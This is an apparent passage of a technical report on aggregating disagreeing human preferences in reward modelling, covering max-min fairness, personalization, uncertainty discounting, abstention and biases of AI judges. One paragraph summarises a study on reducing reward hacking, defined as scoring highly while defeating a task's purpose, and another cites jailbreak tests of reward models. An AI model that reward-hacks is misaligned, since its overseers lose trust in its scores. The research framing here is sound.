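The argument for this rule is that a single reward function follows the majority. Chakraborty and colleagues proved a lower bound on how far a single-reward policy falls short of a group's ideal policy. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks. They also ran an experiment with movie reviews in which most raters wanted positive reviews and didn't care about length, while a minority wanted short reviews and didn't care about tone. The policy trained on a single reward wrote very positive reviews and ignored length, even though short, positive reviews would have satisfied both groups.

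Max-min is easier to justify where a response can seriously harm some people and only mildly please the rest. But it gives the worst-off group a veto, however small the group is and however much others would gain. If the clustering algorithm puts careless raters in their own group, their noisy ratings could skew the whole policy. A small group also provides few labels for training its reward model. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) describes MaxMin-RLHF as the standard fairness approach to diverse preferences but questions whether it protects a minority that is rare in the data.

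### Is max-min well defined?

Shirali and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They proved that, under certain assumptions, comparisons can support only affine combinations of the rewards of different types of user, which rules out max-min. An affine combination is a weighted sum plus a constant, and the average is one example.

The reason is that comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so the data can't show whether all of one group's rewards should be 5 points higher. Suppose two groups have these rewards:

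| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Response B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Response A, after adding 5 for group 1 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Response B, after adding 5 for group 1 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 4.5 |

Max-min prefers B before the change and A after it. The average prefers A by half a point both times.

The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The data show each type's rewards only up to an unknown constant, which can differ between types.
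- A response's combined score depends only on the rewards for that response.
- The combined ranking must be the same whatever the constants are.
- The rewards can take any value within some range, and the combining function is continuous or never falls when a reward rises.

These four assumptions determine only how responses are ranked. For example, the cube of the average is not affine, but it satisfies all four and ranks responses the same way as the average. An average that weights types differently also satisfies them, and Shirali and colleagues accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

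A defender of max-min could reject the first assumption and propose collecting more data than comparisons. If each group also says which responses are acceptable, the developer can set every group's reward to zero at the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable responses. The constants are then no longer arbitrary, but the developer has to assume that "acceptable" means about the same to every group.

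Another option is to give up the second assumption and measure each group's reward relative to something else, which cancels the constants. The developer could measure each group's loss compared with its favorite response. In the example, group 1 loses one point under A and group 2 loses two points under B, so A has the smaller worst loss. The developer could instead measure each group's gain over the current response. If that response is B, switching to A would make group 1 worse off, so B wins. Both versions are well defined, but they give opposite answers, so the developer has to justify the point of comparison. Borda count avoids the theorem in the same way, because it scores a response by comparing it with others, but its results therefore depend on the dataset.

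The defender can also point out that the average compares people in a way the data don't support. The theorem lets each type have its own constant but assumes that a one-point difference in reward means the same for everyone. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone who chooses A 99% of the time has a much larger reward difference than someone who chooses it 73% of the time. The first person may care more, or may just be more careful. If careful people don't care more, the average gives them extra weight for no good reason.

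The theorem is therefore a strong argument against computing max-min from comparisons alone, as MaxMin-RLHF does. Because it concerns only what can be inferred from comparisons, it has no bearing on whether fairness requires giving priority to the worst-off.

### Giving people different responses

All of these rules assume that everyone gets the same policy and that the policy should give a single best response. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, distinguishes three other goals: matching the distribution of answers in a population, following a perspective that someone specifies, and presenting several views in one response. It treats personalization, which fits responses to an individual, as a related but separate problem.

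Matching a population makes sense when the output is supposed to represent that population, as when researchers use a model to predict survey results. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a small Llama model on the shares of people who chose each answer to questions about politics and society. On questions it had not seen, the average distance between its answers and people's was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the original model over the whole dataset. The side effects were harder to predict; for example, a version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost some of its ability to write creatively.

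For ordinary requests, giving answers in proportion to how many people prefer them serves users badly. If 70% of users want answer A and 30% want B, a system that always gives A satisfies 70% of them. One that gives A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, without knowing who is asking, satisfies only $0.7^2+0.3^2=58\%$. Matching the proportions for the whole population can also hide large errors within groups. Wu and Bodhwani describe two groups of equal size, in which 80% and 20% choose an option. A model that reverses the two figures still gets the overall share of 50% right.

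Personalization does better because the response can depend on the user. If half of users value only A and half value only B, any single policy gives them half the possible utility on average, while a policy that takes each user's identity into account can give them all of it. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) turns this idea into a method that needs only one comparison per user. The developer names the groups in advance, and a user can belong to more than one, such as students and parents. The method then finds a policy that no single fixed choice can beat by much within any group. Each group gets the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population, and a group whose members share a favorite response gets close to its best possible result.

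Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning without groups. This means that the group's best single coffee would have been 8% better than what the new method gave it, and 28% better than what Nash learning gave it. Coffee is an easy case, because one person's cup doesn't affect anyone else. The method needs more comparisons when the smallest group is smaller, and it can't help if the named groups don't differ in their preferences.

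When people disagree about style, a setting that users control may be enough. Another option is to train one policy for each reward function in a pairwise calibrated ensemble and let users pick among them. But Shirali and colleagues note that a single policy for everyone may be better where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preference.

Presenting several views suits contested questions that users should judge for themselves, such as whether a city should close more streets to cars. The developer still has to decide which views to include. Wu and Bodhwani argue that a response should be judged by whether it covers positions that people hold or can defend, not by how many views it generates. The approach also can't help with a request for dangerous instructions, which the system must either provide or refuse.

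### Rules that discount disagreement

Several recent methods lower the reward when people or models disagree. The simplest uses a lower confidence bound, which is the mean reward minus a multiple of the standard deviation. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang and colleagues used a multiple of 0.4 to choose the best of several candidate responses. Compared with choosing by the mean, this improved results by 0.06 to 0.18 percentage points on tasks with correct answers, and by 0.24 to 0.38 points on a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness. The gains are consistent but very small. On tasks with correct answers, they can't come from respecting people's disagreements, because a wide spread in rewards there mostly reflects the reward model's uncertainty.

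Siththaranjan and colleagues found a larger benefit from a more cautious rule. They tested their models trained on Anthropic's combined helpfulness and harmlessness data on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers. One version of the model preferred the harmful answer 32% of the time when they scored responses by the mean, but only 13% when they used the 1% quantile, and its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons stayed at 66%. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. The rule worked because a harmful answer can be very helpful by one standard and very bad by the other, and the low quantile reflects the worse rating. This is similar to max-min, applied to standards instead of groups.

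Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, treats disagreement as a sign that the reward is wrong. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Singha's method shrinks the reward wherever several value estimates differ or annotators' scores vary, and it reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in simple simulated worlds. The annotators were three computer programs whose disagreement was noise by design. The method assumes that the reward has larger errors where disagreement is larger. That may be true of noise, but it has no clear meaning when people sincerely want different things.

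A standard deviation penalty can also lower a response's score when some raters like it more. Suppose 100 raters all give a response a 3, then five of them give a revised version a 5 while the rest still give it a 3. The mean rises to 3.1, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.44, so the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations falls from 3 to 2.93. Starting from full agreement, any improvement that benefits fewer than about 14% of raters lowers this score, no matter how much they like it. The average of the lower half of ratings never falls when someone's rating goes up, so it is a better choice for a developer who wants to avoid bad experiences.

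The penalty can also override a clear majority. If 60 raters give a response a 5 and 40 give it a 1, its mean is 3.4, but the penalty lowers its score to 2.62. That is below the score of Middle cluster, which only a quarter of raters put above 3. Over many prompts, a policy trained this way will drift towards inoffensive responses that few people like.

Discounting the labels themselves affects minorities more directly. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) trained reward models for seven countries, including Chile, Israel and South Africa. They used an existing "global" reward model as a reference and gave less weight to labels that contradicted it. In the basic version, a label that contradicts the global model by half a reward point keeps 61% of its weight, and one that contradicts it by 2 points keeps 14%. Oh and colleagues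 argue that a label that contradicts a strong consensus is more likely to be a mistake, and that a country's model should not absorb its raters' most extreme views.

The team then looked at test labels that contradicted the global model. Ordinary training on a country's labels matched 27.4% of them on average. Weighting alone reduced this to 18.2% and lowered overall accuracy from 62.1% to 61.1%. The best version, which also filtered out many of the labels that agreed with the global model, reached 63.4% overall and matched 28.7% of the contradicting ones, so the improvement didn't come from weighting alone. Oh and colleagues suggest that a lower match on these labels may be a sign of balance, and they caution that the labels don't measure a country's authentic values.

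Some of the discounted labels are surely mistakes, but the weight depends only on how strongly a label contradicts the global model, so a careless click and a firmly held local view are discounted in the same way. If the people behind the global model share a blind spot, the labels that could correct it lose the most weight. It is safer to look for careless labels first, by asking raters to label some items again, and to discount only the labels they change.

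### Matching the rule to the disagreement

The table lists rules that a developer could reasonably defend in five situations.

| Situation | Defensible rules | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Careless or inconsistent labels | Relabel the items, then use average reward or the majority vote | Removing sincere dissent along with the mistakes |
| Wide spread without groups | Average reward, or the average of the lower half if bad responses are costly | Bland responses, if the penalty is strong |
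| Camps divided by style | A setting that users control, or personalization based on their own choices | Guessing people's tastes from their demographic group |
| Camps divided by values | Several views where users can judge for themselves, and an openly justified common rule where the system has to act | Treating a moral conflict as a matter of taste |
| A small minority that a response affects seriously | Extra weight for the minority, or max-min with absolute ratings | Too few labels from the minority, or a veto for a group of noisy raters |

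For the last situation, a developer can also exclude any response that most of the affected group finds unacceptable, then choose the response with the highest average reward from the rest. This protects the minority from serious harm without letting it decide every minor question.

Measurement can help a developer work out which row applies, but several steps are moral or political choices that no index makes:

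- Whose preferences count. The people who use a system, the people its answers affect and the citizens of a country are different populations, and a developer can measure polarization in any of them.
- Whether everyone has equal weight, and how to compare the strength of one person's preference with another's.
- How much the majority should give up to protect people who would be badly served.
- Which disagreements are matters of taste. Some people see a response's tone towards religion as a question of style, and others see it as a question of respect.
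- Who makes these decisions, and how people who disagree with them can object.

Shirali and colleagues, whose theorem supports using the average, also call the choice of how to aggregate preferences a social and policy question. If a developer doesn't explicitly choose a rule, standard training roughly applies the Borda count to the preferences of whoever labeled the data.

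## Reporting disagreement and uncertainty

High uncertainty about a response can mean that there are too few raters to show what the population thinks, that the reward model has learned too little about similar responses, or that people really disagree. A single score often combines these three causes, although they call for different remedies.

| Quantity | How to estimate it | What reduces it |
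|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | A confidence interval around the vote share or average rating | More raters for the same item |
| The reward model's ignorance | The spread of predictions among reward models trained separately | More labeled items of the same kind, or a better model |
| Disagreement in the population | Label shares from many raters, or a reward model that predicts those shares | Nothing, although more data measures it more precisely |

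### Twelve votes out of twenty

Suppose 12 of 20 raters prefer A. The estimated share is 60%, and the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for the share in the population:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z=1.96.$$

With $\hat p=0.6$ and $n=20$, the interval runs from about 39% to 78%, so the vote doesn't establish that most people prefer A. If the share stayed at 60%, it would take about 100 raters to push the lower end above 50%. Twenty votes are still enough to show that people are divided, because for any share in the interval, two randomly chosen people would disagree between 34% and 50% of the time.

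The more familiar formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, fails when raters agree. For five votes out of five, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval runs from 57% to 100%, which allows for the possibility that a large minority would disagree but none of them were among the five raters.

A developer can't tell from the 60% or its interval whether the raters form camps, but over many items, camps affect how wide the interval should be. Suppose the same 20 raters each compare 100 pairs of a short and a long response, and the short one wins 60% of the 2,000 votes. If the votes were independent, the margin of error would be about 2 points. But if 12 raters always choose the short response and eight always choose the long one, the extra pairs give no more information about the population, and the interval is still 39% to 78%. When bootstrapping, a developer should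 therefore resample whole raters, with all their labels, rather than single votes.

### What retrained reward models can show

To estimate a reward model's ignorance, a developer can train several copies that differ in their random starting weights or training samples, and measure how much their predictions differ. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares this method with three others, including a Bayesian one that calculates how many different reward functions would fit the training data about equally well. Each method gives a response a reward $r$ and an uncertainty $u$, and therefore a range from $r-\beta u$ to $r+\beta u$, where the developer chooses $\beta$. The chance that A wins then lies between

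$$\sigma\bigl((r_A-\beta u_A)-(r_B+\beta u_B)\bigr) \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma\bigl((r_A+\beta u_A)-(r_B-\beta u_B)\bigr).$$

If A has a reward of 1, B has a reward of 0 and each reward's range extends 0.5 either way, the predicted chance that a person will vote for A is 73%, with bounds of 50% and 88%. The bounds describe how far off that prediction might be because the training data were limited.

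Adding a constant to all of a Bradley-Terry model's rewards changes none of its predictions, so the spread of rewards across an ensemble can overstate disagreement. For example, one model might give A and B rewards of 1 and 0, and another 11 and 10. Both make the same prediction, yet the standard deviation of A's reward is about 7. *RewardUQ* adds a penalty during training that keeps rewards near zero. A developer can also measure the spread of the difference between A's and B's rewards, which the constant doesn't affect.

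No method tested in *RewardUQ* was best across all three training datasets and all model sizes, which ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that kept the language model fixed did much better if it had already been trained as a reward model. Gains diminished as models grew, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. The bounds rarely excluded the observed win rates, with an average error below 0.01, but very wide bounds would rarely exclude them either. The paper therefore also scores how often a method is both confident and right, counting a prediction as confident when the two responses' reward ranges don't overlap.

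Retraining also misses ignorance that every copy shares. In the earlier example of a reward model that can't check math, all the copies would make the same prediction, so the ensemble would show no ignorance.

A narrow interval around a reward estimate does not mean that the raters agree. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) learns a single reward function from raters who differ in how rationally they choose, and quantifies the uncertainty of the estimate. With enough data, the width of such an interval shrinks towards zero however much the raters differ.

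Estimates of disagreement improve most when the training data contain disagreement. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) tested this with a model that scores ambiguity and epistemic uncertainty separately. Training on labels that recorded annotators' disagreement raised the ambiguity score's correlation from 0.523 to 0.785. The epistemic score's correlation stayed between 0.279 and 0.287. This supports estimating the two separately, although a correlation below 0.3 is weak.

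### Disagreement that the question creates

Some apparent disagreement arises because raters must choose one answer even when they find several reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) separates this effect from rater error and from real differences in interpretation. It uses the term "response set" for all the answers a rater finds reasonable.

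For example, suppose 30% of raters think a comment can only be called toxic, 30% think it can only be called civil, and 40% think either label is reasonable. If a quarter of the last group picks "toxic" when forced to choose, 40% of all raters will have picked it. If nine in ten of that group pick it, the total is 66%, and the majority label changes from civil to toxic even though no rater's view of the comment has changed.

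This matters when developers test an AI judge, a language model that rates or compares responses in place of people. They usually check how often the judge matches the raters' majority label. But a judge and a person with the same response set may pick different labels from it, and the test counts this as a mismatch. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial language models as judges of toxicity. The judge selected by the usual tests performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that accounts for response sets.

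A developer can ask raters to mark every answer they find reasonable, or add an option such as "could be either". When raters split 50 to 50 on a comparison, either method helps distinguish indifferent raters from those who disagree with each other, without asking anyone twice.

### Dropping the least certain decisions

One use of an uncertainty score is to decide when a reward model should abstain, meaning that it leaves a decision to a person or another system. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang and colleagues tested this with the model that generates many possible rewards for each response. When it compared two responses, they calculated the share $p$ of reward samples in which one beat the other, and defined the uncertainty as

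$$U = 1-|2p-1|.$$

This is 1 when each response wins half the time and 0 when one always wins. When the model chose the best of several responses, the uncertainty was the estimated chance that the runner-up had a higher reward than the winner.

They then dropped the 30% of decisions with the highest uncertainty. The table shows the results for five sets of tasks with checkable answers and for RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness. The last column is calculated from the other two.

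| Test | Accuracy on all decisions | Accuracy on the 70% kept | Accuracy on the 30% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, average of five tasks | 57.8% | 60.6% | 51% |
| RMB helpfulness, two responses | 80.8% | 88.1% | 64% |
| RMB harmlessness, two responses | 74.0% | 78.5% | 63% |
| RMB helpfulness, best of several | 65.7% | 72.2% | 51% |
| RMB harmlessness, best of several | 61.2% | 68.2% | 45% |

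Accuracy rose by an average of 2.8 points on the correctness tasks and by 4.6 to 7.3 points on RMB. The correctness gains ranged from 1.0 point on programming to 6.2 on math problems. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, accuracy reached 63.7% after the team dropped 20% of decisions but fell to 62.9% after it dropped 30%. The extra 10% were right about 69% of the time, more often than the decisions that remained.

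The score clearly contains some information about errors. A stricter test would compare dropping decisions based on this score with dropping those with the smallest difference in average reward, which works with any reward model. The score can also make a decision look close when raters disagree about how good the responses are but agree on which is better. Suppose half the raters give A a 5 and B a 4, and the other half give A a 2 and B a 1. Every rater prefers A, but the model samples rewards for the two responses independently, so A would win only 75% of the time and $U$ would be 0.5.

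### Errors and conflicts of taste

Abstaining works well for factual errors, because a right answer exists and someone else may be able to find it. If the reward model can't identify which of two proofs is valid, the developer can send them to an expert or a proof checker. This takes some time and money, but the new label can help train the next version.

Adding another judge doesn't resolve a conflict of taste or values. If 12 of 20 people prefer the short answer, a twenty-first person just adds a vote to one side. Leaving the pair out of training doesn't make the system neutral either, because the original model and the rest of the training data will then determine whether the policy writes short or long answers, and whether it complies with or refuses a contested request. The developer therefore still has to choose a rule for contested items.

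Abstaining on contested items can also seem to prevent more errors than it does. If 90% of raters agree on 70% of the pairs and 60% agree on the rest, a model that always predicts the majority choice will match a random rater 81% of the time. If it abstains on the contested pairs, the match rate rises to 90%, even though none of its predictions of the majority were wrong. Accuracy on RMB's helpfulness pairs rose by about the same amount, so accuracy alone can't show how much of that rise came from avoiding errors.

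### AI judges on divided pairs

Evaluations often hide disagreement because an AI judge must pick a winner. Zhang and colleagues gave a language model a standard judging prompt and counted how often it picked a winner rather than calling a tie.

| Raters' votes | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
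| Diverged, with significant preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge picked a winner less often when people saw little difference between the responses, but in MultiPref it picked one as often when people disagreed about which response was better as when they agreed. Zhang and colleagues argue that an ideal judge would call a tie when people disagree. That seems wrong for a vote of three to one, which has a majority. A judge that predicted the share of votes for each response could represent both the majority and the dissent.

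The judge also consistently favored some kinds of response over others. In diverging MultiPref pairs where one response complied with a possibly harmful request and the other refused, the complying response won 68% of the time and lost 18%. When both responses refused, the judge favored refusals that suggested a solution or professional help over those that only said they could not comply. On ambiguous requests, responses that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for responses that asked for clarification.

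The pattern was stronger among the WildBench prompts ranked most divisive. In the 21 cases where some responses complied and others refused, WildBench's judge preferred the complying response every time. In six other cases, one system asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and the judge preferred the other response in five of them. Six cases are too few for a firm conclusion, since the 95% interval for that rate runs from 44% to 97%. The 21 refusal cases are stronger evidence, but they came from the most divisive prompts and don't represent all contested requests.

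Such a bias can change a leaderboard. Suppose two systems are equally good, but only one refuses the contested requests that make up 10% of a benchmark. If the judge always prefers compliance on these requests and splits the rest evenly, the refusing system loses 55% to 45%. A reader would probably attribute the gap to ability, although it comes entirely from the systems' different refusal policies.

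### Reward models on contested responses

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested whether reward models track people's ratings less well when people disagree. They collected 25 ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, for each of 750 responses to open-ended prompts such as "Write a metaphor about time". They correlated the average human rating with the scores of six reward models. The average correlation was 0.33 over all responses. The table shows the correlations for only the most contested responses, according to five measures of disagreement.

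| Measure used to select responses | Top 120 | Top 90 | Top 60 | Top 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the five labels | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.18 | −0.07 |
| Entropy after merging labels into three groups | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Gini impurity | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.13 | −0.04 |
| Pairwise disagreement | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Share of raters outside the largest group | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.38 |

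Jiang and colleagues conclude that the finding holds across measures, but the last row doesn't support this. The correlation disappears among the 30 responses that are most contested by entropy, but is slightly higher than average among the 30 with the highest share outside the largest group. With only 30 responses in each set, the 95% intervals are very wide, roughly −0.42 to 0.30 and 0.02 to 0.65 respectively. The rows for Gini impurity and pairwise disagreement aren't independent evidence, since they rank responses identically when all have 25 ratings. Their small differences probably come from ties at the cut-off.

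A sixth measure, a version of Fleiss' kappa for single items, gave 0.21 for the top 30. If chance agreement is calculated from each item's own labels, this kappa is $-1/24$ for every item with 25 ratings, so it can't rank them. If chance agreement is calculated from the whole dataset, the kappa ranks items exactly as pairwise disagreement does, so the two measures' results should have matched. The kappa row may therefore describe an arbitrary set of responses.

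Part of the drop would occur even with a perfect reward model. A response has high entropy only if its ratings cover most of the scale, which pulls its average towards 3. The selected responses therefore have similar averages, so random error in those averages lowers the correlation more. For ratings like those of Even spread, the average of 25 ratings has a standard error of 0.28 points. If the true averages varied with a standard deviation of 0.2, a reward model that predicted them exactly would have a correlation of only 0.58 with the observed averages.

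The paper's results show how strong this effect can be. The correlation fell to between 0.10 and 0.16 when the team kept only the 40% of responses with the most similar average ratings across all prompts, whether or not raters disagreed about them. A fairer test would compare contested responses with uncontested ones whose average ratings vary as much.

### Removing contested items or scoring them separately

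Zhang and colleagues recommend that benchmarks of general ability use only items on which people agree. They propose finding the divisive items with a reward model that predicts disagreement. Removing those items would stop a judge's bias towards compliance from counting as a difference in ability. The approach makes sense for a benchmark with a narrow purpose, such as measuring factual accuracy.

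Removing diverging pairs from a general benchmark has serious drawbacks. Many of these pairs concern refusals, so a benchmark without them would contain little evidence about how a system handles contested requests. Developers could then change that behavior without affecting their scores. Reward models that predict disagreement are also still too inaccurate to use for choosing which items to remove.

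Scoring contested items separately avoids most of these problems. The main score can cover the items raters agree on. A second table can cover the contested items, showing how often each system complied, refused or asked for clarification, and how many raters in each group approved. A reader who thinks refusing is right can then see which system refuses more often.

A developer can test judges and reward models by comparing their predicted vote shares with the actual votes, using the Brier score, where lower is better. If 60% of people prefer A, a prediction of 60% has an expected score of 0.24, while predicting A with certainty has an expected score of 0.40. This rewards a judge for recognizing a close vote without requiring it to call a tie. Fang and colleagues have prepared vote shares that could be used for this test from several public datasets, including about 20,000 comparisons from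 HelpSteer3, a successor to HelpSteer2.

The separate table needs enough raters per item to identify which items are contested. With four votes per item, many classifications are due to chance, so it is better to sort the items using one set of raters and calculate approval using another.

### A reporting template

The template below covers the facts a reader needs to interpret a measure of disagreement. The example entries describe an invented study in which raters scored 300 responses from 1 to 5.

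| Field | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rater pool | Who the raters are, how the developer recruited them and whom they should represent | 400 adults from a paid online panel, half in the United States and half in India |
| Labels per item | The number per item and per rater, and any labels removed | 20 per response and 15 per rater, none removed |
| Dispersion | The measure, with an interval | Average variance 1.4 (1.3 to 1.5) |
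| Polarization | The measure and its parameter, with results for a second value | Average Esteban-Ray index 0.30 with $a=1$ and 0.60 with $a=0.5$ |
| Group results | The result, interval and number of raters for each group | Average rating 3.6 in the United States (3.5 to 3.7) and 3.1 in India (3.0 to 3.2), 200 raters each |
| Aggregation rule | How labels became training targets or scores, including ties and weights | Mean rating, with equal weight for every label |

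The intervals should come from resampling both raters and items. The polarization entry should state whether it describes the histograms of single items or groups of raters that persist across items. If the study includes a reward model, the developer should also report its accuracy on agreed items and on contested items, and should report the spread among retrained copies separately from the variance among human raters.

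Intervals matter most for the group results because groups are smaller than the whole pool. Suppose the 12 votes for A come from 9 of 12 younger raters and 3 of 8 older ones. The shares are 75% and 38%, with intervals of 47% to 91% and 14% to 69%, and the interval for the difference runs from −5 to 66 percentage points. These votes can't establish a generational divide, but a report with only the two percentages would suggest one.
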